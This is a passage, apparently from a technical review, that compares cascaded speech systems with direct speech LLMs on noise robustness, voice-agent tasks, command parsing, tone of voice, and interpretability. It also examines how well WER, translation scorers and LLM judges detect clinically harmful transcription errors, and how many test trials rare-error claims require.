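Part of that lead has nothing to do with noise. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.850 on clean audio, while the cascade's language model scored only 0.819 when it received perfect text. Avoiding transcription errors can't explain a score above the perfect-text result, so Qwen2.5-Omni was probably better at this test, perhaps because of its additional training. At 0 dB, the loudest noise Billa used, Qwen2.5-Omni's lead was only 0.016 larger than in clean audio. The lead grew substantially only when the noise was louder than the speech.

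A later study of spoken commands gives a cleaner comparison. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni and matched cascades on the same written commands, then tested them on recorded speech with several people talking in the background. On one set of smart-home commands, the larger versions of both systems scored almost the same when given perfect text, with 94.4% for the speech LLM and 93.9% for the cascade's language model. When the background was as loud as the command (0 dB), the speech LLM got 55.3% of the commands exactly right and the cascade 44.8%. With the smaller versions, the cascade was slightly ahead in clean audio and mild noise but fell behind at 5 dB.

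| | Billa | Jung and Choi | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech LLMs | Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni, two sizes |
| Recogniser in the main cascade | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper large-v3 |
| Noise | Several people talking | General background noise | Several people talking |
| Speech | Synthetic English | Synthetic Korean | Recorded English |
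| Task | Topics, sentiment, commonsense questions | Questions about a written passage | Commands |
| Better at 0 dB | Cascade | Speech LLM | Speech LLM on most measures |

The kind of noise cannot explain the conflict by itself, because with background talk the cascade did better in one study and the speech LLM mostly did better in another. The recogniser can't explain it either, since all three studies used the same one. The most likely cause is the choice of speech LLM. Both studies in which direct audio did better used Qwen2.5-Omni, which Billa did not test. Jung and Choi worked on both of those studies, so they are not fully independent.

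The task and the language may matter too. A listener who catches one word in five may still recognise a story about football, but needs to hear the exact object and action to follow a command. Running Qwen2.5-Omni on Billa's tasks, or Ultravox and Gemini on the Korean questions, would separate the effect of the model from that of the task, but none of the three studies did this.

Synthetic speech makes the size of these differences uncertain. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) asked 126 questions that could not be answered from the recordings, and told the systems that they could decline to answer. A synthetic voice and a person each read every passage. A cascade invented answers to 11.1% of the questions with the synthetic voice and 65.9% with human readers. Qwen2-Audio's rate changed much less, from 78.6% to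 72.2%.

A test with synthetic speech alone would therefore have made the cascade look far safer than the speech LLM, but the test with human speech found little difference. The two systems had different language models, but the cascade used the same one throughout, so the change in its behaviour must come from the transcripts. Poorer transcripts made the model more willing to answer, though one might expect garbled text to make it cautious. Synthetic voices alone can't explain why Billa disagrees with Jung and Choi, since both papers used them for these tests, but the voices may have favoured the cascades in both.

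#### Tests of newer voice systems

Newer products have replaced most of the models in these experiments. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice systems on simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line, with two to four requests per call. Direct speech models took the top four places. The first three were Grok Voice, which completed 44.7% of calls, Gemini 3.8 Live (40.1%) and OpenAI's GPT-Live (39.2%). The best cascade, from ElevenLabs, completed 36.4% and beat two older direct models.

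The newer direct products rank higher, but the ranking doesn't show how much of their lead comes from the design, because the language models also differed. Six cascades used GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller language model, while GPT-Live passed its actions to the much newer GPT-5.6. Those six cascades completed between 17.3% and 36.4% of calls. Two of them, built with the LiveKit and Pipecat toolkits, used the same recogniser, language model and synthetic voice, yet one completed 29.4% of calls and the other 17.3%. The software that connects the stages and decides when a caller has finished speaking can evidently matter as much as the models.

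A television in the background was the hardest condition for both designs. Across all systems, completion fell from 38.7% in clean audio to 8.6% with the television on. Street noise did no measurable harm. Some agents answered the television or stopped talking because of it. Grok Voice and GPT-Live performed best, but nine of the 14 systems completed fewer than 5% of these calls. The difficulty is in identifying which speaker to respond to, which SNR doesn't measure.

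A smaller comparison, *InteractionBench* (2026), had no clear winner. GPT-Live scored 68% and a cascade 76%, and the margins of error of four systems overlapped. GPT-Live did much better on the timing of its replies, at 86% against 49%, because the cascade treated every pause as the end of the speaker's turn. A cascade can therefore miss the second half of a request even without any recognition errors.

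### Commands, names and exact values

The command study also includes examples in which a transcription error misled the cascade but not the speech LLM. In one, a speaker said "Heat down" and Whisper wrote "Feet down". The cascade's language model produced a command to deactivate an object called "feet", while the speech LLM turned down the heat. In another, Whisper transcribed "Turn off the screen brightness" as "turn off this room privately". The cascade switched off a privacy mode, while the speech LLM did what the speaker had asked.

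The speech LLM failed differently on a request for rap music. It recognized the request as one for music but gave the genre as rock. Whisper transcribed "rap" correctly, so the cascade got the genre right.

The overall scores only partly match these examples. Direct audio helped more consistently with identifying the speaker's intention than with details such as names, dates and types of music. On a broad set of home assistant requests at 0 dB, the smaller speech LLM identified the intention 32.5% of the time and the cascade 26.2%, but their F1 scores for details were almost identical, at 20.2 and 20.4. With the larger models, the speech LLM was ahead on both.

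Arabic speech gives stronger evidence for direct models. *CV-18 NER* (Saidi, Elleuch and Bougares, 2026) labelled 21 kinds of names and other details in recorded sentences and compared how well systems found them. Its error rates are calculated like WER but count labelled items instead of words.

| System | WER | Errors in the type of item | Errors in type and wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cascade (Whisper-medium, then a text model) | 22.0% | 51.3% | 50.2% |
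| Direct, Whisper-medium | 20.7% | 38.8% | 38.0% |
| Direct, AraBEST-RQ (an Arabic speech model) | 16.0% | 37.0% | 43.5% |

Saidi and colleagues attribute the direct models' lead to removing the intermediate transcript. But these models also produce a transcript, with labels inserted around the names, and the two Whisper-medium systems had nearly the same WER, so transcription accuracy explains little of the difference. Training may explain more, because the cascade's text model was trained on correct transcripts and then had to label faulty ones, while the direct models were trained on the audio itself. A cascade whose text model was trained on a recogniser's real mistakes would be a fairer comparison.

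A lower WER did not guarantee better results in the cascades either. AraBEST-RQ made fewer transcription errors than Whisper-medium (15.1% against 22.0%), but cascades using it made more errors in the type of item (62.7% at best, against 51.3%). The direct approach was also unreliable. Two larger versions of AraBEST-RQ failed almost completely, with WERs above 99%, and Whisper large-v3 did much worse than the medium version. The training set had only about eight hours of speech, which may be too little for large models.

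Current commercial voice models still often record exact values incorrectly. In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) had them phone a simulated person to collect missing details such as names, email addresses and medications. The first value the model recorded was wrong 69% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, 65% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 42% for Grok Voice. A text version of the agent completed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty came from the speech.

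The models handled ordinary formats better than unfamiliar words. They recorded dates correctly under all three sound conditions in 60% of cases, phone numbers in 47% and medications in 2%. They often detected a risk of error, and asked callers to spell or confirm hard values more often than easy ones. But even when they checked a wrong value, they corrected it only 24% to 37% of the time. Sometimes the model repeated the wrong value as if it were correct, or replaced it with another invented one.

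When Ray and Barres gave the models stricter instructions to always ask for the spelling, read the value back and correct it, success under all three conditions rose by 14 to 31 percentage points, but each call took 21 to 28 seconds longer. The simulated caller spelled perfectly and always cooperated, so real callers would probably get worse results. The study included no cascade, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

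### Whether direct models use tone of voice

Direct models could also use tone of voice, which a transcript mostly leaves out. In Billa's tests, though, the three open speech LLMs identified emotion with 30.2% to 43.6% accuracy, while the strongest cascade reached 51.8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the cascade on emotion and beat it by eight points on sarcasm.

Peng and colleagues measured how much newer models gain from the original voice. In this table, the gain is accuracy with the recording minus accuracy with synthetic readings of the same words.

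| What the task depends on | Accuracy, 19 open models | Gain from the voice | Accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gain from the voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recording as a whole, such as emotion or the speaker's identity | 46.7% | 9.8 points | 75.3% | 27.7 points |
| Patterns within it, such as which word the speaker stressed | 33.5% | 3.1 points | 75.4% | 26.4 points |

Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly uses the speaker's voice, while the average open model uses it much less. Information about the voice usually still reaches the open models. A simple classifier using the early layers of Google's Gemma-4 12B identified which of two segments had the higher pitch 97.9% of the time, but the model's own answers were right 49.4% of the time, no better than chance.

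Two other studies place the fault at the same point. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reports that four audio language models encoded speaking style strongly but often did not use it. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) used sentences with the same words in different tones, such as a question and a statement. In seven of 11 combinations of model and test, the tone could be read from the model's internal values but influenced the answer less than a written description of it would have. Changing the relevant values pushed the answers in the expected direction, but only as a general bias towards one tone, and did not restore the correct answer in each case.

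This weakness appears to come more from training than from design. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni further on 219 hours of audio with questions about voices and sounds. Its accuracy on patterns such as stress rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, slightly above Gemini's, while its accuracy on word-based tasks barely changed. The training used question formats from the test, so some of the improvement may come from practice with those formats.

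Tone matters most when it contradicts the words, as when a customer agrees to a payment in a frightened voice. *When Text Misleads* (2026) tested speech LLMs on such conflicts. Those that answered directly were right in 33.6% to 46.8% of cases and chose the answer suggested by the words alone in 29.7% to 39.9%. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* that some voice agents still relied mainly on the transcript. They work for Hume AI, which develops voice technology and has an interest in showing that tone matters.

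A direct model may therefore respond to a hesitant "yes" just as it would to a confident one. Developers also cannot safely rely on another speech LLM to check the responses. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) kept the words the same, varied the tone, and asked Gemini, GPT and open models to judge which reply suited the speaker. They concluded that such judges need thorough testing before anyone relies on them.

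### Finding out what a direct model heard

When a cascade plays rock for someone who asked for rap, the transcript shows which stage the error occurred in. With a direct model, developers have only the recording and the incorrect request the model produced. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) lists this as a drawback of speech models, whose internal stages developers cannot observe or adjust.

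A company can run a separate recogniser alongside the direct model, but this produces only the recogniser's own transcript of the audio. In the heating example, the log would contain "Feet down" although the direct model acted correctly. In the music example, the log would contain "rap", and an investigator could see that something had gone wrong, but not whether the direct model had misrecognised the word or chosen the wrong value afterwards.

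Another option is to ask the direct model for a transcript, but the transcript may match the model's action rather than the recording. If the model misheard a request, wrote "rock" and then played rock, the log would suggest that the user had asked for rock, and the error would be harder to find than with no transcript.

Experiments on written reasoning suggest that this is a realistic concern. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) examined the explanations that two speech LLMs wrote before answering. Edits to the explanations indicated that they generally matched the final answers, but the models often invented explanations even when the audio was corrupted. A transcript is simpler to produce than an explanation and may be more accurate. Researchers could test the concern directly by asking a model for a transcript and an action from each recording, then counting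 how often both contain the same wrong word.

The models are also poor at flagging their own unreliable transcripts. Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, added noise to recordings and asked Qwen2-Audio whether its transcription would be reliable. It usually predicted a reliable transcription, even for recordings where it then got many words wrong. Showing it one reliable and one unreliable example helped only a little.

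Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't expose the problem either. Nesterenko and colleagues drew ten responses from Qwen2-Audio to each question that could not be answered from the recording. For 92% of these questions, all ten responses got the same verdict, usually because the model invented an answer every time. Checking for disagreement between responses was no better than chance at predicting which questions the model would answer anyway.

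Signals inside the model work better. Javadi and colleagues trained a small classifier on the output of Qwen2-Audio's audio encoder to sort recordings by how many words the model would get wrong. It scored 81.1 out of 100, compared with 70.8 for the best existing method. On unfamiliar kinds of recordings, it scored 78.1. If the classifier predicted many errors, a voice agent could ask the speaker to repeat a request before acting on it. But the four categories are ranges of WER, so they don't reflect how much a wrong word matters.

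Nesterenko and colleagues used a similar method to predict invented answers. Given one question that the model would answer wrongly and one that it would decline, their classifier ranked the two correctly 77% of the time. This estimate is rough because the smaller group had only 25 test questions. Both methods need access to the model's internal states, which developers have for open models such as Qwen2-Audio. But a customer using a closed model through a company's online service normally receives only its output.

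## How well the tests themselves detect compounded errors

Nearly every comparison of speech systems depends on an automatic score, such as WER, xCOMET or a rating from a language model. If the score misses the most harmful errors, a dangerous system can do well on it.

### Word error rate against clinicians' judgements

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores with clinicians' judgments of the effects of transcript errors in *WER is Unaware*. They collected 298 patient remarks that a speech recogniser had transcribed at least partly wrong. Some came from real automated follow-up calls after cataract surgery, and the rest from mock general-practice consultations. Two eye doctors compared each faulty version with the correct one and decided whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and if so, whether the clinical impact was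 minimal or significant. The doctors agreed on 79% of the remarks and settled the others by discussion.

Ellis and colleagues then used Kendall's tau to measure how well each score's ranking of the remarks matched the doctors' labels. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows absolute values because some scores rise with quality and others fall.

| Score | What it compares | Kendall's tau with clinical impact |
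|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Runs of up to four words | 0.13 |
| WER | Words | 0.21 |
| Character error rate | Characters | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | Meaning, word by word | 0.23 |
| BLEURT | Meaning, using a model trained on human ratings | 0.37 |
| Best entailment model | Whether each version implies the other | 0.42 |

Scores based on meaning generally did better, but even the best predicted harm only weakly. In one mock exchange, a doctor asked a patient with a possible allergic reaction whether their throat was closing up. The patient answered "Not throat", but the recogniser wrote "not so", which no longer rules out a life-threatening symptom. The WER for the remark was 12%, and the doctors rated the impact as significant. In another exchange, a patient's "been feeling fine" became "it's sitting fine". The WER was 33%, but the doctors saw no impact. Each transcript had two word errors, so the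 WERs differ only because the second remark was shorter. All 28 automatic scores were worse for the harmless transcript.

The sample makes WER look somewhat weaker than it would in everyday use. Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts and deliberately added some very poor ones, so the average WER was about 50%. In a normal set of recordings, many transcripts would have no errors and do no harm, which would raise the correlation. WER would still be poor at separating dangerous errors from trivial ones.

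A high correlation between two scores can also mean that neither adds much to the other. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) found a correlation of −0.95 between WER and BERTScore on speech impaired by weak or poorly controlled muscles. Some of this speech is so hard to recognise that both scores probably reflect how much of the text survived. WER can also overstate the severity of errors. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in a loop and wrote about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence. In a test of 1,000 eight-word sentences, that one output would raise the overall WER by 50 percentage points, though any reader would recognise it as nonsense.

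### When the ranking of systems changes

The order in which systems rank can depend on the score used, which matters even to a buyer who only wants to find the best system and doesn't need to know exactly how harmful each error is.

Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, ran four recognisers on clearly read audiobooks. CRDNN-RNNLM had the lowest WER, at 3.10% against 3.28% for Wav2vec, but Wav2vec had the lowest character error rate, at 0.97% against 1.26%. They also asked 119 people to choose the better of two transcripts in 1,000 pairs. In pairs where all the judges agreed, the preferred transcript had the lower WER 75.5% of the time and the lower character error rate 86.3% of the time. The best meaning-based score had no statistically significant advantage over character error rate.

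Sharma and colleagues recommend reporting character error rate by default. That makes sense for predicting which transcript people would rather read, but not for predicting harm. Dropping a "no" removes only two letters, so it would usually raise character error rate even less than it raises word error rate.

Counting errors only in important words changes the comparison more. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) counts errors only in terms from a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. These terms made up 2.7% of the doctors' words in mock consultations. MedASR, a recogniser trained on medical dictation, had a WER of 42.8% there, compared with 20.2% for Moonshine, a general recogniser. On medical terms alone, the large gap disappeared, with error rates of 24.5% for MedASR and 25.2% for Moonshine, a difference that could be due to chance.

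The medical list doesn't contain "no" or bare numbers, so a transcript that turns "no asthma" into "asthma" gets a perfect score, as does one that names the right drug but gives the wrong dose.

ACE2, a more elaborate score than WER, weights each error by the word's importance and by how much the wrong word differs in meaning from the right one. Thompson and colleagues found that it predicted viewers' ratings of automatic captions less well than WER did, with a correlation of −0.29 against −0.39. Like WER, ACE2 gave automatic captions better scores than broadcast ones, although viewers rated synchronised versions of the two about equally.

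*SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that starts from the worst error in a transcript. An error gets 0 if the situation stays the same, 1 if the listener would understand the words differently but the outcome would not change, and 2 if the outcome would change. Borderline cases fall in between, in steps of a third. The number of errors can add less than a third of a point, so "depart at fifty" instead of "depart at fifteen" would outweigh any number of dropped "um"s, which is not true of WER or NER. However, the score depends on a guess about the outcome, since the wrong time could ruin a booking but might never appear in a summary.

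Lu and colleagues used language models to help grade the training examples, then trained a small model to give the scores. They did this partly because language models' scores can change with the wording of the instructions or from one run to the next.

Ellis and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge. They gave it both versions of each conversation and used software to refine its instructions on examples the doctors had labelled. On 50 new examples, it matched the doctors' agreed label 90% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 82% to 96%. The two doctors' first answers matched the agreed label 94% and 80% of the time.

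Those 50 examples are too few to estimate how often the judge misses a dangerous error. The judge also needs a correct transcript for comparison, and for the cataract calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first draft of that transcript as well. People corrected the draft, but if they overlooked a word Gemini got wrong, the judge would be comparing the recogniser's text with an incorrect transcript.

### Translation scorers that are pipelines themselves

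Many automatic translation scorers compare a translation with the original text. Speech has no original text, so researchers often transcribe the audio first. This makes the scorer a cascade too, and errors in the transcript can make its scores wrong.

Suppose a patient says "I can't take aspirin" and Whisper drops the "'t". A cascade that uses Whisper tells the doctor that the patient can take aspirin, while a direct model translates the sentence correctly. If the scorer also uses Whisper, it will probably get the same wrong transcript. It will then give the dangerous translation full marks and mark down the correct one.

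Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, measured how much transcription weakens a scorer. They used conference talks translated from English into German and Chinese by four systems, with human ratings for about 5,560 translated segments. COMETKiwi, a standard text scorer, had a Kendall correlation of 0.346 with the ratings when it received human transcripts. With Whisper's transcripts, which had a WER of 24.4%, the correlation fell to 0.286. Its agreement with people about which system was better overall fell by less than one point, from 87.7 out of 100. Transcription errors therefore had little effect on how well the scorer ranked systems, but made it worse at finding individual bad translations.

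Another option is to translate a human reference translation back into the original language and use the result as the source text. Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics*, compared back-translations with recognisers' transcripts on 79 language pairs and found the transcripts more reliable when the WER was below 20%. The WER for the conference talks was above that limit. A back-translation can't repeat the recogniser's error, but it requires a human translation, and the translation software may introduce its own mistakes.

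#### Scorers that work from the audio

A scorer with direct access to the audio should avoid the problem and also catch errors of tone. Züfle and colleagues tested this with pairs of translations that differed in one respect. In 1,612 pairs, only one version used the right grammatical gender for the speaker, and in another 15,972, only one fitted the speaker's stress, intonation, pauses, emotion or politeness. Two existing audio scorers, SpeechQE and BLASER, picked the right version no more than about 52% of the time in any language, when guessing would be right half the time.

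Züfle and colleagues then built new scorers. The best was a Qwen2.5-Omni speech LLM trained on human ratings and given both the audio and the transcript. Its scores had a correlation of 0.499 with the ratings, far above COMETKiwi's. But it scored the version with the right gender higher in less than 9% of the pairs, mostly because it gave both versions the same score. Speaker gender could be recovered from the model's internal values, so this is another case of a speech LLM not using information it encodes.

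Some scorers barely used the audio. Züfle and colleagues tested this by replacing each recording with an unrelated one. The correlation for COMETKiwi, which was given transcripts of the replacement recordings, fell by 0.249, but the correlations for two of the new audio-only scorers fell by only 0.02 to 0.03. Those two had evidently learned to rate whether a translation looked good by itself. Such a scorer would rate a fluent translation of a misheard sentence highly, and swapping the recordings is an easy way to detect this flaw.

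In *HydraQE*, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) got better results with a scorer built on a speech recogniser that receives the audio and the translation together. In the official test at the 2026 IWSLT campaign, its correlation with human ratings was 0.291, compared with 0.285 for COMETKiwi with perfect transcripts, 0.227 for SpeechQE and 0.194 for BLASER. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier suggest that the audio contains useful information that even a perfect transcript lacks. However, the lead over COMETKiwi is small, and differences in training could also explain it.

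HydraQE may not catch a dropped "not" because the bad translations created for its training contained much larger errors. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier made them by removing a whole sentence or 30% to 60% of the words, or by replacing about half the text with random words. They avoided small changes because altering one or two words might reverse the meaning or barely change it, and software can't easily determine which. HydraQE also learned from the outputs of two text scorers, MetricX and xCOMET, so it may have picked up their weaknesses.

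#### Scoring a synthetic voice

When the translation is spoken, the scorer has to transcribe the output instead of the input. Koudounas and colleagues used Whisper large-v3 for this and also as the first stage of their three-stage cascade. Because the scorer transcribes different audio from the first stage, it is more likely to add an error than to hide an earlier one. If Whisper mistranscribes a synthetic voice, the translation loses points even if a native speaker would follow it easily.

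That may help explain why the three-stage cascade scored worst for spoken translation from English, although listeners preferred it for medical clips translated into Chinese. The two results come from different recordings, so the scorer may not be the only reason. A recogniser can also make the opposite error and hide a fault that a patient would hear, for example by using context to write "fifteen" when the voice sounded more like "fifty".

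### Judges that read only the transcript

A language model that checks a clinical note against the transcript can't detect an error in the transcript. If the recogniser drops "no" from "no allergy to penicillin", a note that records the allergy matches the transcript.

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) mixed either steady background noise or other people's speech into 272 simulated consultations. Whisper transcribed each version, and a language model with fixed instructions turned the transcript into a structured note with an urgency rating. GPT-5.2 then compared the notes with lists of facts that doctors had checked. It classed a note as unsafe if at least one error could plausibly put the patient at greater risk.

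| Recording | WER | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.5% | 13.6% |
| Steady noise, 15 dB | 17.3% | 27.2% |
| Steady noise, 5 dB | 20.6% | 40.4% |
| Other people talking, 5 dB | 54.7% | 91.5% |

The mildest steady noise raised the WER by only 0.71 percentage points but doubled the share of unsafe notes. The paper gives examples of how noise can change a transcript. In one, the "3 or 4 flights of stairs" a patient could climb before getting breathless became "three or four steps". In another, the words "I take Metformin" (a diabetes drug) were added to a remark about an aching ankle.

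Jiang and colleagues then tried a safeguard. A second pass by the language model removed unsupported claims, and a program deleted safety-related details unless the note quoted the transcript word for word. This lowered the share of unsafe notes from 40.4% to 33.5% in loud steady noise and from 91.5% to 71.0% with other people talking. The check can stop the note-writing model from inventing a drug, but an error already in the transcript, such as "I take Metformin", would pass because the note quotes it exactly.

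The GPT-5.2 judge could catch such errors because its list of facts came from human transcripts of the clean recordings. Sung and colleagues likewise checked their summaries against a human translation. Both methods need a person to transcribe or translate every recording, so companies can't easily apply them to live calls.

### How many clean trials are enough

Even a perfect judge needs many trials to find a rare error. Suppose a system produces a harmful output with probability p each time. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

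(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no harmful output, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A limit of 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 clean trials, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one trial produces a harmful output, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and testers need about 47,000 trials to support the same 1 in 10,000 claim.

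Jiang and colleagues used consultations that last about 11 minutes on average. At that length, 30,000 of them would take more than 5,700 hours to play, and someone would have to check every note.

The rule also assumes that the judge never misses a harmful output. If it catches only 60% of them, testers need 50,000 clean results instead of 30,000. Testers can't rely on WER to choose which outputs to check. Barański and colleagues found that the WERs of segments with and without hallucinations overlapped heavily, and Atwany and colleagues point out that a high WER doesn't always mean a poor transcript.

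The assumption that testers most easily break is that trials are independent. Thirty people who each record 1,000 sentences provide 30,000 trials, but if a harmful error depends mainly on the speaker's accent, the test has effectively sampled only 30 independent cases. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 1 in 10 for the error rate.

### Testing on hard inputs

Testers can find rare errors faster by choosing recordings that are likely to cause them, such as those with long pauses, unfamiliar accents or background speech. Suppose a phone system produces a harmful output in 1 call out of 10,000, and half of those outputs come from the 1% of calls with a television on in the background. The rate for calls with a television on is then 1 in 200, so testers would expect about three harmful outputs from 600 of them, as many as from 30,000 random calls.

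Barański and colleagues used a similar shortcut by labelling only the earnings-call segments on which seven recognisers disagreed most. Whisper large-v3 hallucinated in about one in four of the labelled segments. If the other segments had no hallucinations, annotators would have had to label about 67 random segments to find one.

The everyday hallucination rate is unknown because roughly 54,000 segments were not labelled. If 1% of them also had hallucinations, the overall rate for large-v3 would be 2.4% instead of 1.5%. Checking a random sample of the unlabelled segments could narrow the estimate. If 300 sampled segments had no hallucinations, the rate among the unlabelled segments would probably be below 1%.

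Testers also need to know how common the hard condition is. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, 66.9% of the notes were unsafe when other people were talking at 15 dB, compared with 13.6% for clean recordings. If 5% of a clinic's consultations had such background talk and the rest were clean, 16% of its notes would be unsafe. If 20% had it, 24% would be unsafe. Both estimates are probably too high for a real clinic, because the added voices in the experiment continued through the whole consultation.

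Testing on hard inputs saves far more trials when the aim is to find faults than when it is to show that a system is safe. Even if 600 television calls produce no faults, the other 99% of calls remain untested.

### What each test design can find

Testers can examine a chain in four main ways.

| Test design | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Score each stage separately | A component that has become worse | Small errors that later stages amplify, and good components that work badly together |
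| Replace one stage's output with a perfect one (oracle condition) | How much that stage's errors cost the final result | Which particular errors did the damage |
| Plant errors or add noise | Whether later stages absorb, pass on or amplify them | Errors nobody thought to plant, and how often errors occur in use |
| Test the whole system | Harm in the final output, wherever it began | Which stage caused it, and rare harm unless the test is very large |

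Jiang and colleagues combined the last two designs and so found the unsafe notes that WER had missed. Their results also show why it matters which final output is tested. In the mildest steady noise, the share of unsafe notes doubled, but the urgency rating stayed the same in 93% of consultations, so a test of that rating alone would have suggested that the system coped well.

The study did not include an oracle condition, in which the note-writing model would have received the human transcripts instead of Whisper's. The 13.6% of notes that were unsafe with clean audio could therefore be due to Whisper's errors or to the language model.

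A further control, rewording the transcripts without changing their meaning, would test the explanation for the doubling. In the mildest noise, the notes gained about 273 new factual errors for every 100 extra word errors. Some words probably affected several facts, but language models can also change their answers after a harmless change of wording. If the reworded transcripts also produced many new errors, part of the effect would come from the note-writing model's instability rather than misheard words.

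Testers can run fewer of these tests on direct models, because there is no transcript to score or replace. Testers can still add noise to the recording and examine the final output, or use a matched comparison to estimate what direct access to the audio contributes.

Companies may also test under conditions that are too easy. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) notes that evaluations of medical speech recognition often take place in controlled conditions rather than in the noisy places where doctors work. Ellis and colleagues argue that WER falls short of the safety evidence required for regulated medical devices, and cite ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of such devices. That standard defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, neither of which WER measures.
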